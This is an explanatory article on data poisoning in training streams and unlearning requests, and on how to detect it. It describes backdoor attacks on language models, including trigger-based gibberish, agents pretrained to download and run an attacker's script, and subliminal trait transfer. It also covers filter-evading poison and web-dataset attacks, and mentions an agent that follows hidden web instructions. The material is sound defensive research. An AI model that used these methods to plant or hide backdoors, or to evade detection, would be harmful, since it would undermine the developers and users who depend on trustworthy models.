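# Detecting data poisoning in training streams and in unlearning requests

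## How poison enters a model that keeps learning

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. The attacker writes or alters some of the records that the developer will collect, and ordinary training on those records changes the model's behavior. The attacker needs no access to the model. Spam filters that learn from the messages users mark and language models trained on text from the public web are both vulnerable, because strangers supply their data.

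With a fixed dataset, the developer has time to inspect everything before training starts. Many systems instead learn from a training stream, where data keeps arriving and the developer repeatedly updates the model with it, so inspection has to keep up. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) began the systematic study of poisoning in this setting with *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*. They worked with simple linear classifiers, but their description of the problem is still useful.

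### The update loop

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written θ here. A loss function L measures how badly the model does on a batch of data, and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise that loss fastest. Training takes a small step the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Bₜ is the batch that arrived at time t, and the learning rate ηₜ sets the length of the step. Large neural networks learn by the same loop with some refinements. Language models also train on one batch after another during pretraining, their long first phase on general text.

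An attacker who controls a few records in batch Bₜ controls part of the gradient and therefore part of the parameter update. Each gradient depends on the current parameters, which depend on every earlier batch, so one poison record at step 10 also changes what the model learns from clean data at step 1,000.

A defender can look for poison at four points in the loop:

- When a record arrives, its content and its origin are open to inspection, and the model has not yet touched it.
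- Before the update, the developer can compute the gradient that the batch would produce and hold it back if it looks wrong.
- After the update, there is a new set of parameters to test, and an old set to return to.
- In use, the model's answers to real inputs may show behaviour that no earlier test brought out.

Detecting poisoning "in real time" means detecting it before the damage is done, so delay matters as much as accuracy. The tolerable delay depends on when the model goes into service. Wang and Chaudhuri separate two cases. In the semi-online case, only the model at the end of the stream matters. The attacker tries to maximise the harm f(θ_T) of that final version, and an alarm on the last day is still in time. In the fully online case, every version is used as it appears, as with a tool that predicts market prices. The attacker then tries to maximise the sum of f(θₜ) over all steps,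 so each step of delay adds to the harm.

The order of the data matters too. Wang and Chaudhuri study an attacker who knows the whole stream and can alter at most K records. One of their strategies alters one run of consecutive records. Another alters a burst at the start to teach the model the wrong rule, then spaces the remaining changes evenly to reinforce it. On four datasets, attackers who exploited the order did far more damage than those who ignored it. Learners whose learning rate shrank quickly were more vulnerable, presumably because the later, clean batches changed the parameters too little to undo the early harm.

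### What attackers aim for

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall quality. Someone who wants to ruin a spam filter might mark thousands of ordinary messages as spam, until the filter makes so many mistakes that people switch it off.

Targeted poisoning changes how a model behaves on a chosen subject and leaves its other behaviour unchanged. For example, a shop owner might poison a spam filter by marking only a competitor's newsletters as spam. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) built targeted poison for language models from short questions and answers that always favour one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault.

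A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Suppose an attacker sends spam containing the phrase "blue heron invoice" and uses accounts they control to mark it as harmless. The spam filter learns to let messages with that phrase through, and the attacker includes it in fraudulent messages the next month. Routine tests do not reveal the backdoor because the test messages don't contain the phrase.

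Clean-label poison has a label that looks correct to a human who inspects it, and it can serve any of these aims. In the spam example, the attacker would send real newsletters that contain the phrase, and honest users would rightly mark them as harmless. Each record is correct, but together they train the model to associate the phrase with harmless mail, and a reviewer who reads them one at a time has little chance of noticing.

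How much poison an attacker needs depends heavily on the aim. The damage from indiscriminate poisoning, unlike that from backdoors, seems to depend on the poison's share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in the share ε of poisoned text, and measured how much worse the poisoned model predicted clean text. Under the textbook assumptions that the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at its minimum, poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The loss is almost flat near a minimum, so the damage grows only with ε², and halving the poison cuts the harm to a quarter. The measured damage instead followed a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent varied with model size and training time. They propose that rare, extreme examples in the data break the smoothness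 assumption. On either account, an attacker needs far more poison to spoil a corpus ten times larger.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is a huge amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

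They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size received about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of one), so the largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, which made 72 models.

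Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. To detect this, the team measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, although those documents made up only 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

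In Anthropic's account of the project, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models produced normal text in response to the trigger until they had seen roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The backdoor then emerged rapidly and reached full strength by 200 to 300. A detector that raised the alarm at the fiftieth document would have prevented this backdoor, but one that needed 300 would have been too late.

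Producing gibberish on command is a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour, but Souly and colleagues found that attacks teaching other behaviours also depended on the number of poisoned examples. In one experiment, they resumed training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further on a small specialised dataset) to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference in that experiment. Further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor, and they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

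In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether a much more dangerous behaviour, downloading and running a script from the attacker's address, survives later training on clean data. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that contained the word "anthropic". Given this trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller agents. The largest agent's scores on normal tasks matched those of unpoisoned models.

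The most effective poisoned documents here simply stated the rule in prose, for instance in a programmer's note about a routine fix. They worked far better than imitation transcripts of the behaviour, which reached 3.2% under the same conditions. A filter that searches for suspicious transcripts would miss these documents.

These results do not show that 250 documents are enough to plant dangerous behaviour. A poison rate of 0.1% meant about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. This effect is weak, but the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. The number of documents needed seems to depend on how hard the behaviour is to plant, and nobody has yet published that number for a frontier-sized model.

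The attacker must also get the documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the odds of doing this through comments posted under web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for quality and language. At these rates, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Automated tools could make that many attempts.

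The brand preferences they implanted were less durable than Hu's backdoor. At a 0.1% poison rate, a 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning reduced this gap from 19 points to under 3. Larger models kept less of the effect than small ones, whereas Hu and colleagues saw the reverse. The two experiments differ in the behaviour tested, model size and measure of success, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible.

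### Poison Fountain

Some people poison training data openly, as a protest. Poison Fountain came to public notice in January 2026, when Futurism described it as a project to trick AI companies' web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, into taking in data that sabotages the companies' models. An unnamed source said the project's members work for major US AI companies. Website operators who take part forward crawlers' requests to the project's server, which generates a new piece of faulty code or text each time.

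Most of what is known about its effect comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. Of those, 68.0% contained at least one real defect. For example, one program wrote a blank exactly when there was a value to save, and a sports report named a baseball team that does not exist, the Fort Worth Astros.

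They then ran the output through public versions of the filters that developers use to clean training data. The filters passed 93.6% of the faulty code, compared with 95.0% of real code from public repositories. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the text passed, depending on the set of filters. Most of the text rejections came from a formatting rule that also rejects genuine technical manuals.

Material that passes the filters matters only if crawlers collect it. Zhang and colleagues found 14 captures from the Poison Fountain server between January and June 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training sets draw on. AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers store, so the total number of captures could be much higher. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the server's output, and its effect on models remains unmeasured.

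The effect so far may well be small. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* links the project to research in which a small amount of malicious data was enough to poison a model. The best-known such result, in which 250 documents were enough, concerns backdoors. Poison Fountain serves general errors, which makes it indiscriminate poisoning. The effect of that kind of poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the corpus, and fourteen pages among billions is a negligible share.

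Other campaigns have had more success getting their articles into Common Crawl. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted 37 English-language articles from the pro-Russian Pravda network there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Stories of quick success deserve more caution. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that online groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary can repeat a page it has just retrieved, so the episode is not evidence that the claim entered any model's training data.

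### Taking data out again

Developers also have to remove data from models they have already trained, usually because of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a trained model may have memorised it. Developers may also need to repair a model after someone discovers that its training data was poisoned. An unlearning request names the records to remove, called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is called the retain set. Carrying out the request changes the model's parameters, so requests give outsiders, including attackers, a second way to influence the model.

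Deleting the records from storage does not change the model. The developer can't simply subtract their contribution either, because every later update built on it. The sure method is to retrain from scratch on the retain set. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) based a definition of unlearning on this method in *Machine Unlearning*. Because training involves chance, the same data can yield many different models, so the definition compares distributions of models. Unlearning is exact if training on a record and then unlearning it produces the same distribution as never having trained on it.

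Their own method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), meets that standard with less computation. The developer splits the data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models vote on the answer to each query. Each record influences only one model, so only that model needs retraining to remove the record. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the parameters before each new slice, so retraining can restart from the last save before the record was added.

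With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues removed data 4.63 times faster than by full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers, while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, removal was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, because each model was trained on too little data. Starting from an already trained network recovered most of the lost accuracy. Sharding also stops being worthwhile once there are about three times as many requests as shards. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) nevertheless builds on SISA, because removing one class of data from an ordinary network meant retraining all of it.

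Approximate unlearning changes the trained model directly. As *ERASER* (2023) describes the bargain, such methods give up exactness to save computation and memory. The simplest is gradient ascent on the forget set F, which is the update loop with its sign reversed:

θ′ = θ + η ∇L(θ; F)

Each step makes the model worse at predicting the records it should forget. These steps do not exactly reverse the original training, and the loss can rise without limit, so too many steps damage the model's other abilities. Developers therefore often mix in ordinary training steps on the retain set. The result may resemble a retrained model, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

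### Measuring a detector

A poison detector can make two kinds of error: it can flag clean records or let poisoned ones through. The table gives two cases. The first comes from a test of *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for multimodal training data. A quarter of the test records were poisoned, and the counts are scaled to 1,000 records. The second is an invented stream of a million records, 250 of them poisoned.

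| | *TraceGuard* test | Invented stream |
|---|---|---|
| Poison flagged | 250 | 225 |
| Poison missed | 0 | 25 |
| Clean records flagged | 250 | 9,998 |
| Clean records let through | 500 | 989,752 |
| Recall | 100% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 1% |
| Precision | 50% | 2.2% |

Recall is the share of the poison that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless records that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged records that are poison. *TraceGuard* caught all the poison in this test but also threw away a third of the clean data. The invented detector has a much lower false positive rate, but about 98 of every 100 records it flags are harmless because poison is so rare in the stream. A team that reviews flagged records by hand would have over ten thousand to read.

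Most detectors give each record a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to flag it. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random malicious item scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The code filters in Zhang and colleagues' test rejected 6.4% of Poison Fountain's code and 5.0% of real code. Treated as a detector with that single threshold, they have an AUROC of about 0.51, which is close to guessing.

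Attack success rate measures the harm that remains after filtering. It is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. In another *TraceGuard* test, where half the data was poison, the filter removed half the records and caught 92.13% of the poison. A comparison method was given the true amount of poison, which does not identify the poisoned records. It also removed half the records but caught only 50.80% of the poison. The attack success rate was then 4.40% with the filter and 20.33% with the comparison method.

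If a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned documents, a detector can miss some and still prevent it. The 25 poisons missed in the invented stream are well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But the attacker can plant more documents, and at 90% recall, 2,500 planted documents would leave about 250 in the data. In a stream those documents arrive over time, so a detector's delay also needs to be measured, as the number of poisoned records the model has learned from before the alarm.

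## Checking records as they arrive

A check at intake can detect poisoning sooner than any other detector, but it has the least information: the record, what the developer knows about its origin, and data to compare it with, such as a set of records known to be clean.

### Where a record came from

Origin checks examine where a record came from and whether it has changed, without considering what it means. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character produces a different code. If a dataset's publisher lists a hash for every record, a developer can recompute the hashes after downloading and find every record that has changed. A digital signature also identifies the signer, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, though anyone can verify it. A source history shows who supplied or edited a record, and when. These checks take very little compute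 compared with training on the record.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two attacks that show why such checks are needed. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content afresh. In a split-view attack, the attacker takes over an expired domain on the list and puts new content there, so the developer downloads something that the compilers of the list never saw. A frontrunning attack exploits sites such as Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and which publish periodic snapshots. The attacker edits an article just before a snapshot, so the edit stays in the snapshot even if volunteers soon undo it on the site. The paper concludes that attackers could poison a substantial fraction of a dataset in these ways at reasonable cost, and proposes low-overhead defences.

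A hash would expose the swapped web page, because the new content would no longer match the list, but it would also reject every page that its owner had legitimately updated. A matching hash shows only that a record hasn't changed since the publisher computed the hash, so it would not expose the Wikipedia edit, which was already in the snapshot by then. The article's edit history is more useful here, because a developer could accept only text that has survived for several days. This would give volunteers time to undo vandalism but make the training stream several days less current.

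Signatures have a similar weakness. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the attackers behind a worm named Miasma hijacked publishing credentials in June 2026 and released malicious versions of 32 software packages under a Red Hat name. The packages carried integrity signatures under SLSA, a standard for verifying how software was built. Stolen credentials would work just as well for signing a poisoned dataset.

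Poison can also reach records that the developer's own systems produce. Some developers train agents on logs of other agents working on the web. If a web page contains hidden instructions and an agent follows them, the log of its bad behaviour enters the training data from a trusted source.

The same worry now applies to the datasets and models that developers share. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report published in November, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study that measured such an attack by fine-tuning two small open models on about 2,400 clean records of coding sessions mixed with poisoned ones. With about 600 poisoned records,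 the trigger set off the attack in 33% to 63% of trials on code the agents had not trained on, depending on the model and the attack. With about 1,200, the range was 84% to 95%. With 240 or fewer, the one attack tested never worked on code the agents had not trained on.

It would be hard to slip that much poison into someone else's data, but in this scenario the attacker owns the dataset, trains the model and publishes the checkpoint. The people who download it therefore have no records to inspect. They may even prefer the backdoored model, because after some further training the smaller version scored 35.6% on a test of terminal tasks, against 31.0% for the clean model. A hash would only confirm that they had downloaded the checkpoint the attacker published, so it is more useful for them to check who the publisher is.

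### Records that look out of place

When a record's origin doesn't show whether it can be trusted, the developer has to examine its content. Most filters score each record by how unusual it is and reject records that score above a threshold. In the table, x is a record written as a list of d numbers (for an email, the count of each word), y is its label, and μ_y is the class centre, the average of all records with that label. The two classes are + and −.

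| Filter | Score | Work per record |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the class centre | ‖x − μ_y‖ | One pass over d numbers |
| Slab | Absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y) | One pass over d numbers |
| Main directions | ‖x − ββᵀx‖, where β holds the k directions in which the data varies most | About k passes over d numbers |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest stored record | Comparison with every stored record, unless an index narrows the search |
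| Loss | ℓ(θ; x, y) | One run of the model |
| Negative impact | Error after training with the record, minus error without it | At least one extra training run |

The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. Suppose a spam filter counts the words "invoice", "meeting" and "Tuesday", and the average spam message scores (4, 0, 1) while the average honest message scores (0, 4, 1). A real spam message that repeats "Tuesday" might score (4, 0, 7), which is 6 away from the spam centre. An honest message that an attacker has labelled as spam, with scores (0, 4, 1), is only 5.7 away, so the distance filter would reject the real spam message first. The slab filter scores the two messages 0 and 32, because it ignores "Tuesday", which has the same average count in both classes.

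The loss filter uses the model to determine which features matter. A wrong label is one possible cause of a high loss. But if the developer trained that model on poisoned data, it may already fit the poison well, giving poisoned records a low loss. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) describes Trim, which attempts to avoid this problem, as the best defence then available for models that predict a quantity. Trim fits a model to part of the data, keeps the records with the smallest errors, fits a new model to those, and repeats until the selection stops changing. To use Trim on a training stream, the developer would have to hold back a window of records and fit several models to it before releasing any of the records.

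### How much damage a filter can still allow

A filter that stops every known attack may fail against the next one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated a ceiling on the damage from any attack at all. Let F be the set of all records that the filter would accept, and suppose the attacker adds εn poison records to n clean ones. For any model θ, define

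U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean records) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any record in F)

The second term covers the worst case, in which every poison record is the most damaging one the filter accepts. So whatever the attacker adds, the total loss of θ on the full data, divided by n, is at most U(θ). Training selects the model with the lowest loss on the full data, so the trained model's loss is also at most U(θ). Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean records alone is at most U(θ) too. This holds for every θ, so the developer gets the tightest ceiling by minimizing U(θ).

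The guarantee holds only if the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on new data and the filter keeps the clean records that matter. The loss must also be convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), which is true of simple linear classifiers but not of neural networks. The calculation needs clean data, which a developer under attack may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues present the calculation as a way to compare filters at the design stage.

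They applied it to linear classifiers protected by a combined distance and slab filter that used the true class centres. On two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The guaranteed ceilings on the error were 7% and 10%. On IMDB reviews, poison equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, which gave the attacker many ways to build harmful records that passed the filter.

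A real filter has to estimate the class centres from incoming data that may include poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues computed the centres this way, 30% poison raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. The poison had shifted a class centre and tilted the slab, which let in records that the original filter would have rejected. With 5% poison or less, they could still certify that both image tasks were safe.

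*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presented attacks designed to evade the first five filters in the table, each fitted to the poisoned data. The filters removed 5% of each class and the attacker added only 3%, so in principle they could have removed all the poison. The attacks still raised the error of a linear spam classifier trained on the Enron email collection from 3% to 24%, and the error on IMDB reviews from 12% to 29%.

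The attacks place poison records close together. A lone odd record is far from its neighbours, but in a tight group of six, each record has five others close by, so the nearest-neighbour filter doesn't flag it. A group also gets past the loss filter, because a model that learns to fit one member fits them all. Grouping doesn't have to weaken the attack. For two common kinds of linear classifier, Koh and colleagues proved that if the filter's limits are fixed and have a simple (convex) shape, an attacker can take any model they could produce with many different poison records and produce it with copies of just two, one per class. A developer could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to make the copies differ.

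Grouping poisoned records does not get them past the distance and slab filters, because 3% poison barely moves a class centre. The attacker instead searches for the most harmful records that stay within the filter's threshold.

This attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which few real attackers would. The poison could also look odd to a person, because a harmful set of word counts need not correspond to any sensible sentence. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters, so outlier filters do stop attackers who ignore them. But a good test score against such attackers is weak evidence that a filter will stop an attacker who has studied it.

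Much of the weakness comes from fitting the filter to data that the attacker can influence. A developer can avoid this by fitting it to a trusted reference set, which contains no poison records that would make new ones look normal. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analyses distance and slab filters for training streams in this setting, where the attacker knows the filter but cannot change it. For linear classifiers, the paper derives conditions under which no number of poison records can steer the model to a given target. Each accepted record can move the parameters only in certain directions, and if none of those directions leads towards the target, adding more records doesn't help. However, a fixed filter will reject more and more legitimate data as that data changes and the trusted set becomes outdated.

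### Training with and without the record

A more direct test is to see what a record does to the model. The developer trains once on a dataset D and once on D plus the candidate record z, then compares the errors E on a clean validation set V:

impact(z) = E(model trained on D and z; V) − E(model trained on D; V)

The developer rejects z if the impact is above a threshold, which gives the method its name, "reject on negative impact". The developer does not need to know what poisoned records look like, and the method accepts even a very unusual record if training on it does not make the model worse.

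The cost is an extra training run for each record. That is tolerable for a small spam filter, which trains in moments, especially if D is a small sample of the data. It is out of the question for a language model. A cheaper estimate uses the update loop: if the developer took one training step on z from the current parameters θ, the loss on V would change by approximately

−η ∇L(θ; V) · ∇ℓ(θ; z)

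A positive result is a warning sign. It means the two gradients point in opposing directions, so training on z would make the model worse on V. The developer can compute the gradient on V once per batch and reuse it, so checking each candidate takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step on it.

Both versions work best when a single record does visible harm. In a large dataset, the effect of one record will usually be smaller than the chance variation between training runs. Poison that works only when there are many poisoned records also passes, because each record has too little effect alone. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were not enough to plant the backdoor, so testing one document at a time would probably have found nothing. Testing all the records from one source together would give a clearer signal, but only if the attacker used few sources. Even a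 working backdoor may not change the error on V, because V does not contain the trigger.

### When almost every record is clean

Suppose 250 poisoned documents are hidden in a stream of 100 million, and a filter catches 99% of poison with a false positive rate of 0.1%. No test described so far shows a text filter this good against an attacker who knows about it. The filter would flag about 248 of the poisoned documents and miss two or three. It would also flag about 100,000 clean ones:

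precision = 247.5 / (247.5 + 99,999.75) ≈ 0.25%

Only about one in 400 flagged documents is poison. At one minute per document, a person would need about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work, to read all the flagged documents.

The filter also can't show that an attack has taken place. If it flags each clean document independently with a probability of 0.1%, the number of flags in a clean stream of this size has a standard deviation of about 316, so the 248 extra flags would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

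Yet for a developer who discards every flagged document unread, this filter works very well. The corpus loses 0.1% of its text, and the two or three remaining poisoned documents are far too few to install the backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied. To get 250 documents past the filter, an attacker would have to get 25,000 into the stream. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on web pages, that would take about 19 million attempts, compared with 190,000 without the filter. Low precision is a problem for people who have to investigate each alarm, but for a developer who just discards the records, the false positive rate matters more because it determines how much clean data is lost.

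Discarding every flagged record does little harm when clean data is plentiful and the flagged records are much like the rest. Web text for pretraining usually meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because filters make their mistakes in clusters. A filter could remove most of the text in a rare language and still discard no more than 0.1% of clean text overall. In a stream of hospital records, the strangest 0.1% may include the only examples of a rare disease. Koh and colleagues point out, without testing it, that an attacker might place poison so that a developer throws out especially valuable clean records.

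If discarding every flagged document would lose too much data, the developer can run a slower test on the flagged documents alone. If that test catches 90% of the poison and has a false positive rate of 1%, about 1,000 clean documents and 223 poisoned ones remain flagged, and precision rises to 18%. A person could read all of these in about twenty hours. The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, which is unlikely if both rely on the same oddities.

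### Filtering text for language models

The usual loss filter for text is perplexity. A language model reads a document of T tokens and assigns each token wₜ a probability p, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

The random tokens in Souly and colleagues' main experiment would probably raise perplexity enough to stand out. Hu and colleagues planted their malicious command using prose notes that read like ordinary technical writing, so perplexity is unlikely to distinguish them from genuine documents. Quality filters have the same weakness, as the Poison Fountain test showed. A developer could ask a language model to flag any document that recommends downloading and running a script, but that would also flag many genuine installation guides.

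The poison in the coding-agent attack is easier to see because the records included written reasoning that explicitly mentioned the trigger and the malicious command. Anyone who read the records would notice this reasoning, and a text search could find it. When Syros and colleagues removed it, success on unfamiliar code fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Future attacks may be harder to spot, since Syros and colleagues cite separate work in which a poisoned model produces the attacker's output while its reasoning looks harmless, and they suggest that their own attack could develop similarly.

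Inspecting the training data would reveal nothing suspicious in experiments on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Experimenters instruct a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and the teacher then generates unrelated material, such as continuations of number sequences. A student model trains on the numbers alone and sometimes acquires the trait, naming the cat as its favourite animal and making cat puns, although the training data never mentions cats. Each record is just a list of numbers, so a keyword search has nothing to match and a human reviewer has no reason to object.

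The effect has conditions that limit its use as an attack. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the teacher and student came from different base models. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues later showed it in Gemma-3-4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only a small set of added parameters. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so it is uncertain whether LoRA also explains the OpenAI results.

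An attacker would therefore need a teacher built on the same base model as the target. This is easy if the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model, and much harder if the target's developer has never released the weights. For this kind of poison, a record's origin is more informative than its content. A developer who knows which model generated each synthetic record can reject those from an untrusted model that shares a base with the one in training, even when every record looks harmless.

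## Looking for poison inside the model

A record that looks harmless can still have an unusual effect on the model that trains on it. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, called the input's features. In an image classifier, the early layers respond to edges and colours, and the later ones to whatever has helped the network predict the label. If a trigger predicts the label well, training strengthens the network's response to it, which can make poisoned records distinguishable from clean ones by their features in the later layers.

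Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to photographs of trucks and labels them "deer". The trained network labels both real deer and marked trucks "deer", but it uses the animal's shape to classify the real deer and truck features together with the mark to classify the trucks.

A model's internal features can also reveal a backdoor that its answers no longer show. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) edited one layer of a backdoored image classifier, after which the trigger worked on only 1.5% to 7.8% of images. The earlier layers still stored the trigger, and one to ten further training steps brought the attack back. A model that learns from a stream will always take further training steps.

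To inspect features, the developer needs full access to the model, and the model must already have trained on the poison, at least in a trial run. Otherwise it will not have learned to respond to the trigger.

### Spectral signatures

The best-known method of this kind comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It has seven steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
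2. Take all the records with one label and collect the feature vector R(xᵢ) of each from a late layer.
3. Subtract their mean, R̄, from every vector.
4. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the centred vectors vary most.
5. Give each record the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
6. Remove the records with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned records the developer expects.
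7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from scratch on what is left.

In an example with 100 records that share a label, 95 are clean and 5 are poisoned. Along v, the clean records have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the poisoned ones are all at 6. The overall mean is 5 × 6 / 100 = 0.3. A clean record then scores 1² + 0.3² ≈ 1.1 on average, and a poisoned one scores (6 − 0.3)² ≈ 32.5. A developer who expects at most five poisoned records removes the seven or eight with the highest scores, which will include all five.

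The algorithm doesn't need the poisoned direction as an input, because the poison helps determine v. The variance along a direction is the average of all the scores, here 0.95 × 1.09 + 0.05 × 32.49 ≈ 2.7. Without the poison it would be 1. If the clean records have a variance of about 1 in every direction, the poisoned direction has the largest variance, so step 4 finds it.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, each marked with a coloured pixel, an X or an L. In most runs the method removed all but a few of them. In the worst run, 57 of 250 stayed in the data, but the retrained model misclassified only 2.0% of marked images, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without poison. When they applied the same calculation to the raw pixels, the signal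 was too weak to detect.

The method discards a lot of clean data because the developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose. To catch 250 poisoned images, step 6 removes about 375 images from each of the ten classes. The retrained models were as accurate as before, but CIFAR-10 has more similar images than the models need.

Tran and colleagues also proved that the method works if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

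where the left side is the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned feature vectors, ε is the poisoned share and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. With 5% poison, the averages must be about 11 spreads apart, and with 0.1% poison about 77. The example above succeeds at a distance of 6 because its clean records follow a bell curve, whereas the proof also covers data with many more extreme values. Still, the formula shows what happens as poison becomes rarer: it has to lie further from the clean data to remain visible.

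### When the poison hides in a quieter direction

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) clusters the same features. It takes the last hidden layer's features for one label, compresses them to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A small, well-separated group is suspicious.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two groups whether or not the data is poisoned. The developer has to judge whether the split means anything, and often it doesn't. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that many clean sets of images split more sharply than sets that contained backdoor samples. In *Check Your Other Door!* (2021), an attack that hides its trigger in an image's frequencies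 and poisons 0.4% of the data left no separate group for activation clustering or spectral signatures to find.

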